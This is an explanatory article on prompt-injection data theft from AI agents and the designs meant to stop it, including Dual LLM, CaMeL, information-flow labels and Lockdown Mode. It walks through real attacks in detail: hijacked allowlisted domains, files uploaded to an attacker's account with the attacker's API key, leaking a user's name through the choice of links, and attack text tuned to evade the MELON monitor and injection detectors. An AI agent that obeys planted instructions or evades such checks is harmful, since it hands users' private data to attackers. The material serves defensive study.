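Limiting an agent to trusted domains does not protect data if an attacker can take over one of them. Salesforce's Agentforce agents could display images from a domain that the company had once used but allowed to expire. In an attack called ForcedLeak, disclosed in September 2025, researchers at Noma Security registered that domain and planted instructions in a web form for sales enquiries. The agent then sent them customers' details in an image request. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce recovered the domain and began blocking its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

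Google made the mistake of including webhook.site in the default list of sites that Antigravity's agent could visit in its browser. Anyone can create an address on that site and read every request sent to it. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes how a planted instruction made the agent send a programmer's cloud credentials to such an address.

The email application Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, presumably because the address belongs to Google. But the same address hosts Google Forms, which can save whatever a request contains, as Willison explained in January 2026. An attacker could set up a form and read the stolen data there. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the problem.

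Restricting one tool doesn't protect data that another tool can reach. In the Antigravity attack, a setting stopped the agent's file reader from opening the credentials file, so the model printed the file with a terminal command instead.

Claude Cowork leaked files through Anthropic's API, the service through which software uses Claude. Code in Cowork's sandbox could reach only a short list of sites, but the API's address was on the list, so the network control allowed traffic to it. The API also accepts file uploads, and the key sent with a request determines whose account receives the file. An attacker could put their own key in the planted text, and Claude would then upload the victim's files to the attacker's account.

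Rehberger had reported this attack to Anthropic on 25 October 2025, before Cowork existed. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how an attacker could use Claude's code-running feature to take files of up to 30 megabytes each. Anthropic closed the ticket an hour later as out of scope, then said five days later that such leaks were in scope and that closing the ticket had been a mistake. But the route was still open when Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after the release, shows the attack stealing loan documents from a folder that the user had connected for the agent to analyze.

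In October, Rehberger suggested limiting the sandbox to the logged-in user's account, and Anthropic's eventual fix does much the same. A proxy that all API traffic must pass through now rejects any request without the session's own token. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

Anthropic now treats each entry on an allowlist as a "capability grant", meaning that listing a domain gives the agent every function that domain offers. Even a short list can therefore permit a lot. Claude's default list also included GitHub and two large package libraries, where anybody can open an account and publish. Rehberger thought it quite possible that some of those sites would allow similar attacks. An allowlist that included GitHub would not have stopped the GitHub connector leak, in which an agent copied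 private notes into a public pull request.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes two more problems with lists of trusted sites. Many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link can begin at a listed address and end at the attacker's. A short list also triggers frequent alerts, which can train people to click through without thinking.

### A rule about exact addresses

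A rule can also apply to the full address of a page. Anthropic did this with the web fetch tool it released to developers in September 2025. Claude could open an address only if it had already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message, in search results or on a page Claude had fetched. It could not open an address it had composed itself.

A tool that refuses new addresses blocks the standard method of data theft, because adding private data to the end of an address makes it a new one. The consumer version of Claude had the same limits, and Willison (2025) confirmed in a test that it could not open an address it had put together itself.

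He also saw a weakness in Anthropic's rule. It accepted addresses from text the software labels as the user's message, where developers often paste strangers' text. He would have preferred a rule that permitted only addresses the user had typed. Anthropic's documentation, *Web fetch tool*, mentioned a "residual risk" and suggested limiting the number of fetches, restricting the tool to known domains, or turning it off.

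Ayush Paul's attack on Claude's memory, published in July 2026, exploited Claude's permission to open links found on fetched pages. It used a website for a fake coffee shop to get the user's name, city and employer. According to the site's first page, an AI assistant had to identify its user and could do so only by browsing an alphabetical directory one letter at a time. The page had a link for each letter. When Claude chose a letter, the site returned another page with new links for the next one.

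Every address that Claude opened had appeared on the previous page, so the rule permitted all of them. Paul's server recorded the order of the requests, which revealed the words. According to Willison (2026), the site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the address would have seen nothing odd.

The rule had stopped Claude from writing a message into an address, but choosing among prepared addresses is also a way to send a message. The amount of information in each choice depends on how many links the page offers:

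*bits per request = log₂(number of links)*

If a page has 26 links, one for each letter, each choice of link carries about 4.7 bits. A ten-letter name contains about 47 bits and takes ten requests after the first page has loaded. An attacker can reduce the number of requests by putting more links on each page.

| Links on each page | Bits per request | Requests for a ten-letter name |
|---|---|---|
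| 2 | 1 | 48 |
| 26 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 676, one for each pair of letters | 9.4 | 5 |

Paul's pages had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen. *The Read-Only Lie*, a blog post on the attack by dyb, estimates that the three answers took about 30 requests and carried some 143 bits. That is about 18 characters of ordinary stored text, whereas one upload to Anthropic's file service could carry 30 megabytes. Anthropic's rule had therefore greatly reduced how much data could leak, and it would have protected a long contract fairly well. But some valuable secrets are short. A 20-character access key made of letters and digits would take 20 requests from pages with 62 links each.

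An agent limited to a few fetches can still leak data. If a developer allows five, the first can load the attacker's opening page and the other four can each follow one of 26 links. That gives 456,976 possible combinations, more than enough to identify one employer on a prepared list.

The attack also revealed Paul's home town, which he had never told Claude. According to dyb, Claude worked it out from the name of a high-school programming event. An attack like this might expose a person's address even if they had checked their saved memories and found no address there.

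Anthropic responded by no longer letting Claude open links found on fetched pages. It paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. The fix makes Claude less convenient to use. If a manual is spread over twenty pages, Claude can't click through to the next one, and the user may have to supply the address or ask for another search. dyb proposes a milder rule, under which Claude could follow links only on sites the user had named in that conversation. This would have stopped an attack from a page Claude found by searching, but not from one the user had asked it to open.

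dyb counts six disclosures about leaks from Anthropic's products between October 2025 and July 2026, and argues that patches close one channel at a time while each new tool can open several. The count somewhat overstates the variety, since at least three of the six used the file-upload service. The upload route does support the wider complaint, because it stayed open long enough for a second product to inherit it.

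### OpenAI's version

In January 2026 OpenAI described a different rule for exact addresses. The company runs a crawler, a program that explores public web pages as a search engine does, with no access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT can open an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded it. Because the crawler found the address without seeing the conversation, the address is unlikely to contain the user's private data. For any other address, the software either sends the agent to look elsewhere or shows the user a warning.

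This defense would have hindered Paul's coffee shop attack, because the shop's server generated new pages as Claude spelled out the letters. But the choice among existing addresses can still carry information. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* raises the possibility of an attacker assigning a letter to each of several indexed pages. For a ten-letter name, 260 public pages would be enough, one for each letter in each position. The attacker would have to get them all into the index and then get the model to visit the right ones in order, which is more work than Paul's attack needed but still feasible.

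OpenAI claims only that the rule, which it calls Safe Url, prevents quiet leaks through the address itself. A page that passes may still contain lies or planted instructions. OpenAI also applies the rule to searches and page visits in Deep Research and to navigation in the Atlas browser.

### Lockdown Mode

An agent can leak data through its choice of which web address to visit, but only if the attacker's server receives the requests. OpenAI removed those requests with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that it announced for organizations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. With the setting on, ChatGPT browses only saved copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An attacker who publishes a page for each letter therefore can't see which ones the model reads.

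OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the other restrictions:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Images | ChatGPT doesn't fetch them from the web and may not show them in answers |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Users can't approve network access |
| File downloads for analysis | Off, though users can upload files themselves |
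| Connected apps on personal accounts | Off where live access or changes would conflict with the protections |
| Connected apps in managed workplaces | Administrators decide |

These are fixed restrictions in the software. Willison liked the design because it directly targets the outbound channel without relying on an AI system that an attacker might subvert. OpenAI also switched off some features entirely because it could not give firm guarantees about them.

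The last row of the table is difficult for administrators to put into practice. OpenAI advises them against letting an agent make changes in an app, even a trusted one, unless they are confident that no attacker can see the result. Under that advice, an agent could update a calendar that only trusted colleagues can see, but it should not post to a public GitHub project. Administrators have to know who can see the output of each app, and in a large company that changes often.

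OpenAI describes the setting as suitable for "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives and the security teams of prominent organizations, and says most people don't need it. But its usefulness depends more on what a person keeps in ChatGPT than on their job title. A family doctor who pastes in patients' letters may have more to protect than many executives.

Lockdown Mode doesn't keep planted text out of the context. An instruction in an uploaded file or a saved web page can still make an answer wrong, and someone might act on that answer. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents every leak, and lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks. The mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, users' ability to share conversations or the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so programmers would have to restrict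 Codex separately. Users can switch the mode off for a single chat, which gives an attacker a reason to plant text that makes ChatGPT recommend doing so.

Willison infers from the existence of Lockdown Mode that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) supports this inference, acknowledging that some network features carry risks the industry hasn't fully addressed. OpenAI introduced an "Elevated Risk" label for them in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. The features that Lockdown Mode turns off for lack of firm guarantees stay on for other users, who rely on the model's training, the Safe Url check and their own response to warnings. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses.

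Making the mode optional is still defensible, because Deep Research and agent mode are among the main reasons to connect ChatGPT to anything, and many users would switch off a default that removed them. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, acknowledged the loss of functionality and called the trade-off worthwhile for people at elevated risk. But users have to know about prompt injection to see why they would give those features up.

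## How do designers keep private data and untrusted content apart?

Restricting where an agent can send data works well when its job involves only a few destinations. It helps less with a job like answering customers' emails, where the agent has to read a stranger's text, look up an account and reply to an address it has never used. For such jobs, designers try to let the agent use both private data and untrusted text while preventing the text from determining what happens to the data.

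### Splitting the work

The simplest measures, such as running separate sessions, need no new design. A user can research a company on the web in one session that has no access to any accounts, and draft a contract from internal files in another that opens no web pages. The first lacks private data and the second lacks untrusted content, so neither meets all three conditions of the trifecta. The separation fails if the user pastes the research into the second session or if a shared memory carries it there.

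A read-only connector removes an outbound channel, as it would have done in the Supabase attack, but only for that one service.

Narrow credentials reduce the private data an agent can reach. If the user's GitHub access token covers only one public repository, an injection can't make the agent open the private ones. The agent loses all access to private data only if everything the token covers is public.

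None of these measures helps when a single task needs both private data and untrusted content. Suppose a supplier emails to ask which of its invoices are still unpaid. To answer, the assistant has to read a message from outside and then open the company's accounts. The user could read the email and type the question into a clean session, but would be doing much of the assistant's work.

### A planner that never reads the mail

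Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A "privileged" model takes the user's requests and can use tools. A "quarantined" model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the developer assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them, runs the tools and stores the results.

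Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email.

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model writes a call to fetch the email and store it under the label $VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it. The privileged model sees only the label.
4. The privileged model writes a call for the quarantined model to summarize $VAR1.
5. The controller replaces the label with the email's text and sends it to the quarantined model. **The attacker's text reaches a model here**, but that model can only write text.
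6. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model that the summary is ready.
7. The privileged model writes an instruction to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the user the actual summary.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's messages, the quarantined model may well try to follow it, but it can't call tools, and the privileged model never receives the instruction.

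Willison allows one exception to the rule that the privileged model must not see the quarantined model's output. If the quarantined model only has to sort an email into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. An attacker might get a complaint filed as an invoice, but can't use the category name to send the privileged model instructions.

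He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and one mistake that lets raw text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The quarantined model can still mislead the user. Planted text could, for example, make it produce a block of scrambled private data and tell the user to paste it into a website for a reward.

### CaMeL

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere pointed out another weakness, which Willison (2025) explains with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans to find the notes, extract the address and document name, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model does the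 extracting, so text hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

The researchers' system, CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), keeps the two models and adds controls on the data. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, using only the user's request. The interpreter that runs the program records which values came from which others. Each value carries tags for its source and who may read it. The researchers call these tags capabilities, though they work differently from the access tokens that Hardy proposed for the Tymshare compiler. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, then runs the call, blocks it or asks the user.

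In the earlier mail example, a user asked for a summary of five unread messages, and a stranger's message told the assistant to forward three emails and delete the evidence. With CaMeL, the privileged model would write something like this:

```
messages = get_unread_mail()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize these messages", messages)
show_user(summary)
```

The privileged model wrote the program before any software fetched the mail, and no line in it forwards or deletes anything. The stranger's instruction enters at the second line, where it can at most corrupt the summary.

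The tags matter when the user's own request involves sending something, as when the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

| Step in the program | Where the result came from | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the last email | Outside the user's control | Always allowed |
| Extract Bob's address from it | Outside, because the address derives from the email | No check, since the quarantined model has no tools |
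| Send the reminder to that address | | Allowed if the user already trusts the address, otherwise the user must approve |

If planted text has replaced Bob's address with the attacker's, the new address won't be on the user's trusted list, and the reminder won't be sent until the user approves it. Bob's real address would also need approval if the user had never trusted it before, so some honest users will have to make an extra click.

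The split can also improve privacy. The privileged model never reads the mail, so a company could use a powerful model on someone else's servers for planning and a small model on the user's own computer for reading.

### What AgentDojo measures

Researchers often test such defenses on AgentDojo, a simulated environment built for this purpose (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It covers four settings: an office workspace with mail, calendar and files, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker's goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. In each case, the injection is placed somewhere the agent would read it while doing the task.

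Ordinary code then inspects the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker got what they wanted. The researchers avoided using another model as the judge because a successful injection might fool that one too. They report three measures:

- the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks
- the share of test cases in which it completes the task despite an attack, with no harmful side effects
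- the attack success rate

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) give the best comparison of recent models with and without CaMeL. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under a coordinator and used a larger set of attacker goals, which gave 949 cases per model.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
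| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **12.9%** | **0.2%** |

CaMeL made a large difference to two older models and almost none to the newest two, which already resisted nearly every attack in the test. Flash Lite's low figure is less impressive, because it completed only 28 percent of the ordinary tasks, and a model that weak often fails at the attacker's task too. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero may only mean that the attacks were weak. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of CaMeL's main advantage, which is that its protection of the plan doesn't depend on how persuasive an attack is.

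In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had passed untrusted text to another as part of an instruction. In one case, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites, one of which contained an injection. The coordinator copied text from that site into its message to the Slack agent, whose privileged model treated the whole message as the user's request and added a step that sent a malicious link. After Peters-Gill and colleagues made agents send instructions and data separately, with the data under labels the receiving planner can't open, no attack succeeded.

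### The cost in usefulness

Reports of how many ordinary tasks CaMeL can complete vary widely. CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, and *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a paper on AI in healthcare, likewise says it solved most of the tasks. But when *SecureClaw* (2026) reran it on the full benchmark, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing defense, completed 59.

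The rerun used an adapted version of CaMeL. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's result before it has seen one, so it needs an exact description of the result's format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to get reasonable performance. Setup details like this could make a rerun score badly even if the design is sound.

They also tested these defenses on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks. Putting CaMeL in every agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models are probably better at planning around what they can't see. The extra rule about messages between agents lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average.

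A stronger model won't prevent the loss of usefulness when an agent's next step depends on what it reads. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks of this kind. For example, a shopping agent might reach a checkout page that requires it to log in first, and then need a code that arrives by email. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, whereas GPT-4o without a defense completed 53 percent. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but that means little because it completed no tasks.

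Li and colleagues designed every task to require a change of plan, so CaMeL's zero doesn't predict how it would do on typical work. They found that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, an older benchmark, required one, so AgentDojo rarely tests for the problem. Many jobs that people give to agents need replanning. For example, a coding agent asked to fix the bug described in an issue can't know which files to change until it has read the issue.

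### What CaMeL lets through

CaMeL controls which tools run and what data goes into them, but it doesn't ensure that the text an agent writes is true. The planted message in the mail example can still add a false meeting change to the summary or keep an urgent request out of it. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*. A paper that describes itself as the best work in its field may get a better review, although the agent makes no forbidden tool call. *Why Trust Your Agent?* notes that in medicine, the most harmful injection may be one that changes the content of a report.

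An attacker can also influence a choice that the plan leaves open. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to plan for everything that might appear. Its programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than 4 for AgentDojo tasks. One common branch closes a cookie notice if it appears. The researchers triggered that branch by putting a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, which could lead the agent to click through to a malicious site while still following its plan. The design kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

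CaMeL's protection also depends on the tools not being malicious. Qu and colleagues describe an image-making add-on with hidden code that steals a login key. A plan that correctly calls this add-on would still run the hidden code. Attackers planted hundreds of malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public library.

Finally, somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden, and the risk that people who see too many approval requests will start approving everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he struggles to think through such policies himself. Strict policies block useful work or produce constant approval requests, while loose ones may allow data to be sent to an attacker's address.

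### Six patterns for narrower agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees. They propose six ways to limit agents so that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects.

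| Pattern | How it works |
|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text |
| LLM map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no |
| Dual LLM | Willison's privileged and quarantined models |
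| Code-then-execute | The model writes its plan as a program, as in CaMeL |
| Context-minimization | The software removes the user's prompt from the context once it has served its purpose |

The patterns give up different amounts of usefulness. A customer-service bot that can only show a link to the last order or open the password page fits the first pattern, and planted text can't redirect it because it never reads the results of its actions. Plan-then-execute suits a request to email today's schedule to the boss. A malicious calendar entry could change the body of the email but not the recipient. With map-reduce, a planted instruction in one file can get that file counted as an invoice but can't affect how the other files are read.

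This separation is harder to apply to coding agents. The paper suggests having a quarantined model turn outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. The coding agent would then lose the explanations and examples that make documentation useful. Willison (2025), in a post of the same title, liked the paper but wondered whether a creative attacker could fit a harmful instruction into a 30-character name.

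### Labels that follow the data

Taint tracking can keep untrusted text from steering an agent without fixing the plan in advance. The software labels data by its source and blocks actions that the labeled data must not influence or reach. The agent can decide each step as it goes, within limits that depend on what it has read.

The crudest version is a single yes-or-no flag. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) tested one on a coding agent. Once the agent had read anything from outside or any sensitive file, the software blocked it from writing files, running commands or using the network. This stopped all 12 test attacks, but it also stopped 10 of 12 ordinary jobs, because those 10 began with an issue, a comment or a crash log. The other two could finish because they needed nothing from outside.

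*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which labels each piece of data. One label marks whether the data is trusted, and another lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result carries the restrictions of both. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one file, and Ben, Carl and Dina may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. The planner can leave untrusted text in a labeled variable, as in the dual-model design, or open it, which limits what the planner can do next. With its policies switched on, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. It also completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more with OpenAI's o1.

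In 2026 Microsoft researchers built a successor, PRUDENTIA, which tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email listing ten tasks. If the agent opens the email as untrusted text, the user has to approve each action. PRUDENTIA can instead ask the user to vouch for the email once and then carry out all ten. On AgentDojo it completed up to 9 percent more tasks than FIDES without any human approval, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. However, if the email contains a hidden eleventh task that the user doesn't notice, vouching for the email approves that task too.

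Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual way of measuring usefulness is unfair to these defenses. Studies report losses of up to 30 percent in completed tasks, but they compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected one that may do anything without asking. Real products often ask before they act. GitHub's Copilot Chat needs approval for any tool call that does more than read. A labeling system can save work compared with such a product because it asks only about actions it can't show to be safe. The argument holds for products that ask, but people who already let their agents run without approvals would still see fewer tasks completed.

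A different approach is to check the agent's program before it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which the agent writes its actions in the programming language Scala. Secret files arrive in a sealed container, and the program can process their contents only with functions that have no outside effects. If the program tries to send the contents somewhere, the compiler rejects it. When the agent prints a secret, the user sees the real text but the agent sees only asterisks. A separate trusted model can summarize a secret document, but the summary stays sealed too.

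The researchers tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of passwords and confidential documents. They combined 12 tasks with 10 injections and added 11 requests in which the user asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone with authority.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a leak, TACIT's protection on | 0 of 131 | 0 of 131 |
| Trials with a leak, protection off | 2 of 131 | 11 of 131 |
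| Usefulness score, protection on | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Usefulness score, protection off | 83.3% | 88.3% |

TACIT blocked every leak in one test, with little apparent downside. Without it there were 13 leaks, but only 3 came from injections. The other 10 came from the user's own requests, so the test gives limited evidence about prompt injection. On AgentDojo's standard tasks, TACIT blocked every injection but one. Writing in Scala barely affected ordinary performance. MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7 percent of a set of real coding problems this way, compared with 43.3 percent using normal tool calls.

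TACIT protects only data marked as secret, and it can't control what an outside program does once the agent starts it. An agent could also leak information slowly through its response times.

Some researchers accept a weaker security guarantee in exchange for flexibility. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) records where each input to a tool call came from, learns what normal runs look like and has a model judge doubtful cases. It blocked 94.3 percent of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1 percent of ordinary runs. Nobody has to write policies for it, but a persistent attacker can look for attacks it misses.

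### What these designs owe to the trifecta

The main designs predate Willison's post on the lethal trifecta, published on 16 June 2025. He proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. He wrote about CaMeL in April 2025, FIDES appeared in May, and he reviewed the six patterns three days before the trifecta post. All three papers cite his dual-model proposal. Their labels and capabilities come from decades of research on operating systems and information flow.

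Willison's trifecta post drew on this work. He refers developers to a couple of recent papers on defenses, evidently CaMeL and the six patterns, but adds that neither helps people who combine tools themselves. Ordinary users can't rebuild an assistant around two models, but they can decline to connect a third tool.

The 2026 systems also build on the older dual-model design, which Peters-Gill, Foerster, Kolluri and Odersky and their colleagues all present as a foundation or a precedent. The trifecta's influence is clearer in the rules that companies set for their agents, such as Meta's Agents Rule of Two and Stripe's controls, and in reviews of existing products. *ASTELD*, for example, uses the trifecta to explain the flaw in OpenClaw's design, where the model that reads strangers' messages runs with the same full privileges as the tools.

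## Can a better model or a reviewer replace these restrictions?

Every restriction described so far makes an agent less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode turns off ChatGPT's Deep Research, and CaMeL's fixed plans fail when a task changes partway through. Companies that sell agents would rather keep the capabilities and make the attacks fail. They can train the model to ignore planted text, or have the user or a second model review each action.

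Willison does not accept a better model or a reviewer as a substitute for removing a condition, because in application security "99% is a failing grade". An attacker who wants a company's files can keep rewording an attack until one version gets through, and one may be enough. A spam filter that misses 1 percent of junk mail is excellent, since each missed message does little harm.

Developers reply that a resistant model, a second check on its actions and monitoring for repeated attempts can together make a capable agent acceptable, even if each sometimes fails. In the summer of 2026, Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack" on its coding agent, and that the remaining risk was far lower than with an average human reviewer.

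### What retries are worth

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

For a defense that stops 95 percent of attacks, *p* is 0.05. The chance that 14 attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 percent, so the attacker has about a 51 percent chance of getting through at least once. If the defense stops 99 percent, the attacker needs 69 attempts for even odds, and at 99.9 percent they need 693, which is still a small number of emails to send.

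Anthropic's measurements show how far real attempts depart from this formula. VentureBeat reported the company's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have had a 90 percent chance of success within 12 tries and near certainty long before 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with Anthropic's extra safeguards. Retrying therefore helped less than the formula predicts, but 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time, even with the safeguards.

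The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Attack success rates therefore depend on the task and the attacker as well as the model, and a rate measured in one setting may be a poor guide to the rate in another.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defense against a fixed set of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defenses against attackers who could adjust to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all sell models that need such defenses.

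Most of their attacks ran in a loop: software proposed planted texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to write better texts. Two of the twelve defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks. The table gives the success rate of an adapted attack against each defense.

| Defense | How it works | Adapted attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | Over 95% |
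| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt that software has optimized | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate model looks for attacks | Over 90% each |
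| PIGuard | A separate model looks for attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 95% |

Several of these defenses had looked excellent against fixed attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1 percent of AgentDojo's standard attacks, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that it let through 2 percent.

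An attacker can exploit the design of a defense such as MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarize the tool results. The user's request is absent from this second run, so if the agent makes the same tool calls, planted text must have caused them. Without any information about MELON, the search software found attacks that worked 76 percent of the time. When the researchers gave it a description of the defense, it wrote text that told the model to take the harmful action only when not summarizing, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

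The separate detection models failed because many successful injections read like ordinary office rules, such as a policy on what to do after rescheduling a meeting. A detector that blocked all such text would also block a lot of genuine mail. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a useful, limited part of a defense because they stop careless attackers with little effort.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of defenses and tasks, the search software succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded on all of them. The comparison slightly favors the humans because one person's success counted for the whole group, but a popular product also faces many attackers.

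Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions. They tested whether someone could break each defense, not how much effort it would take, and the software attacking the detectors could see their confidence scores. A stranger emailing a company's assistant normally gets no such feedback. The twelve results therefore don't predict how often ordinary criminals would succeed, but they do show that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence of security. None of the twelve defenses took a capability away from the agent, so the results aren't evidence against that approach.

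### Training on the right attacks

StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers failed even though their developers had trained the models on attacks. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier research on image recognition, where training on attacks helped only when new ones kept emerging during training. OpenAI's GPT-Red works on that principle. According to *PISmith* (2026), a paper on a similar attack tool, OpenAI trained the attacker and a group of defending models at the same time, rewarding the attacker for successful injections and the defenders for resisting them and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods.

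Training a model on many successful attacks can still leave it poorly defended. He, Wang and colleagues compared two published attack tools in November (*PIPETTE*, 2026). Both tools train an attacking model by rewarding it for successful injections. They ran each tool against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks, then retrained Qwen on the attacks that had worked.

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
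|---|---|---|
| Success rate during practice | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Later hijackings of the retrained agent, at worst | 47.5% | 27.5% |

The last row shows the result for the strongest of three attacks that the retrained agents had not encountered in training. The agent retrained using the tool that found more attacks was easier to hijack.

The researchers attribute this to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it can earn its reward by repeating it. Both tools penalize similar attacks, but they judge similarity by wording. RL-Hammer met its requirement partly by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text, according to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). An agent trained on thousands of rewordings may learn to resist only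 a few tricks.

The experiment was small. The two rates correspond to 19 and 11 hijackings out of 40 tasks, a gap that could partly be chance, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers had also chosen tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the original Qwen, so both retrained versions were probably harder to hijack than the original. The experiment therefore shows that training on more attacks can protect a model less well than training on fewer, more varied ones, but not that training on attacks is worse than no training.

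PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, sorts attacks by technique and gives the attack tool extra reward for new ones. Agents trained this way resisted nearly all fixed attacks. When an attacker could rewrite the text over about 250 tries, it succeeded on 0 to 10 percent of the 40 difficult tasks, depending on the model. That is a large improvement, but the attacker still succeeded on 4 tasks against the weakest of the three models. The hardened Qwen also completed 65 percent of its ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 62 percent before training.

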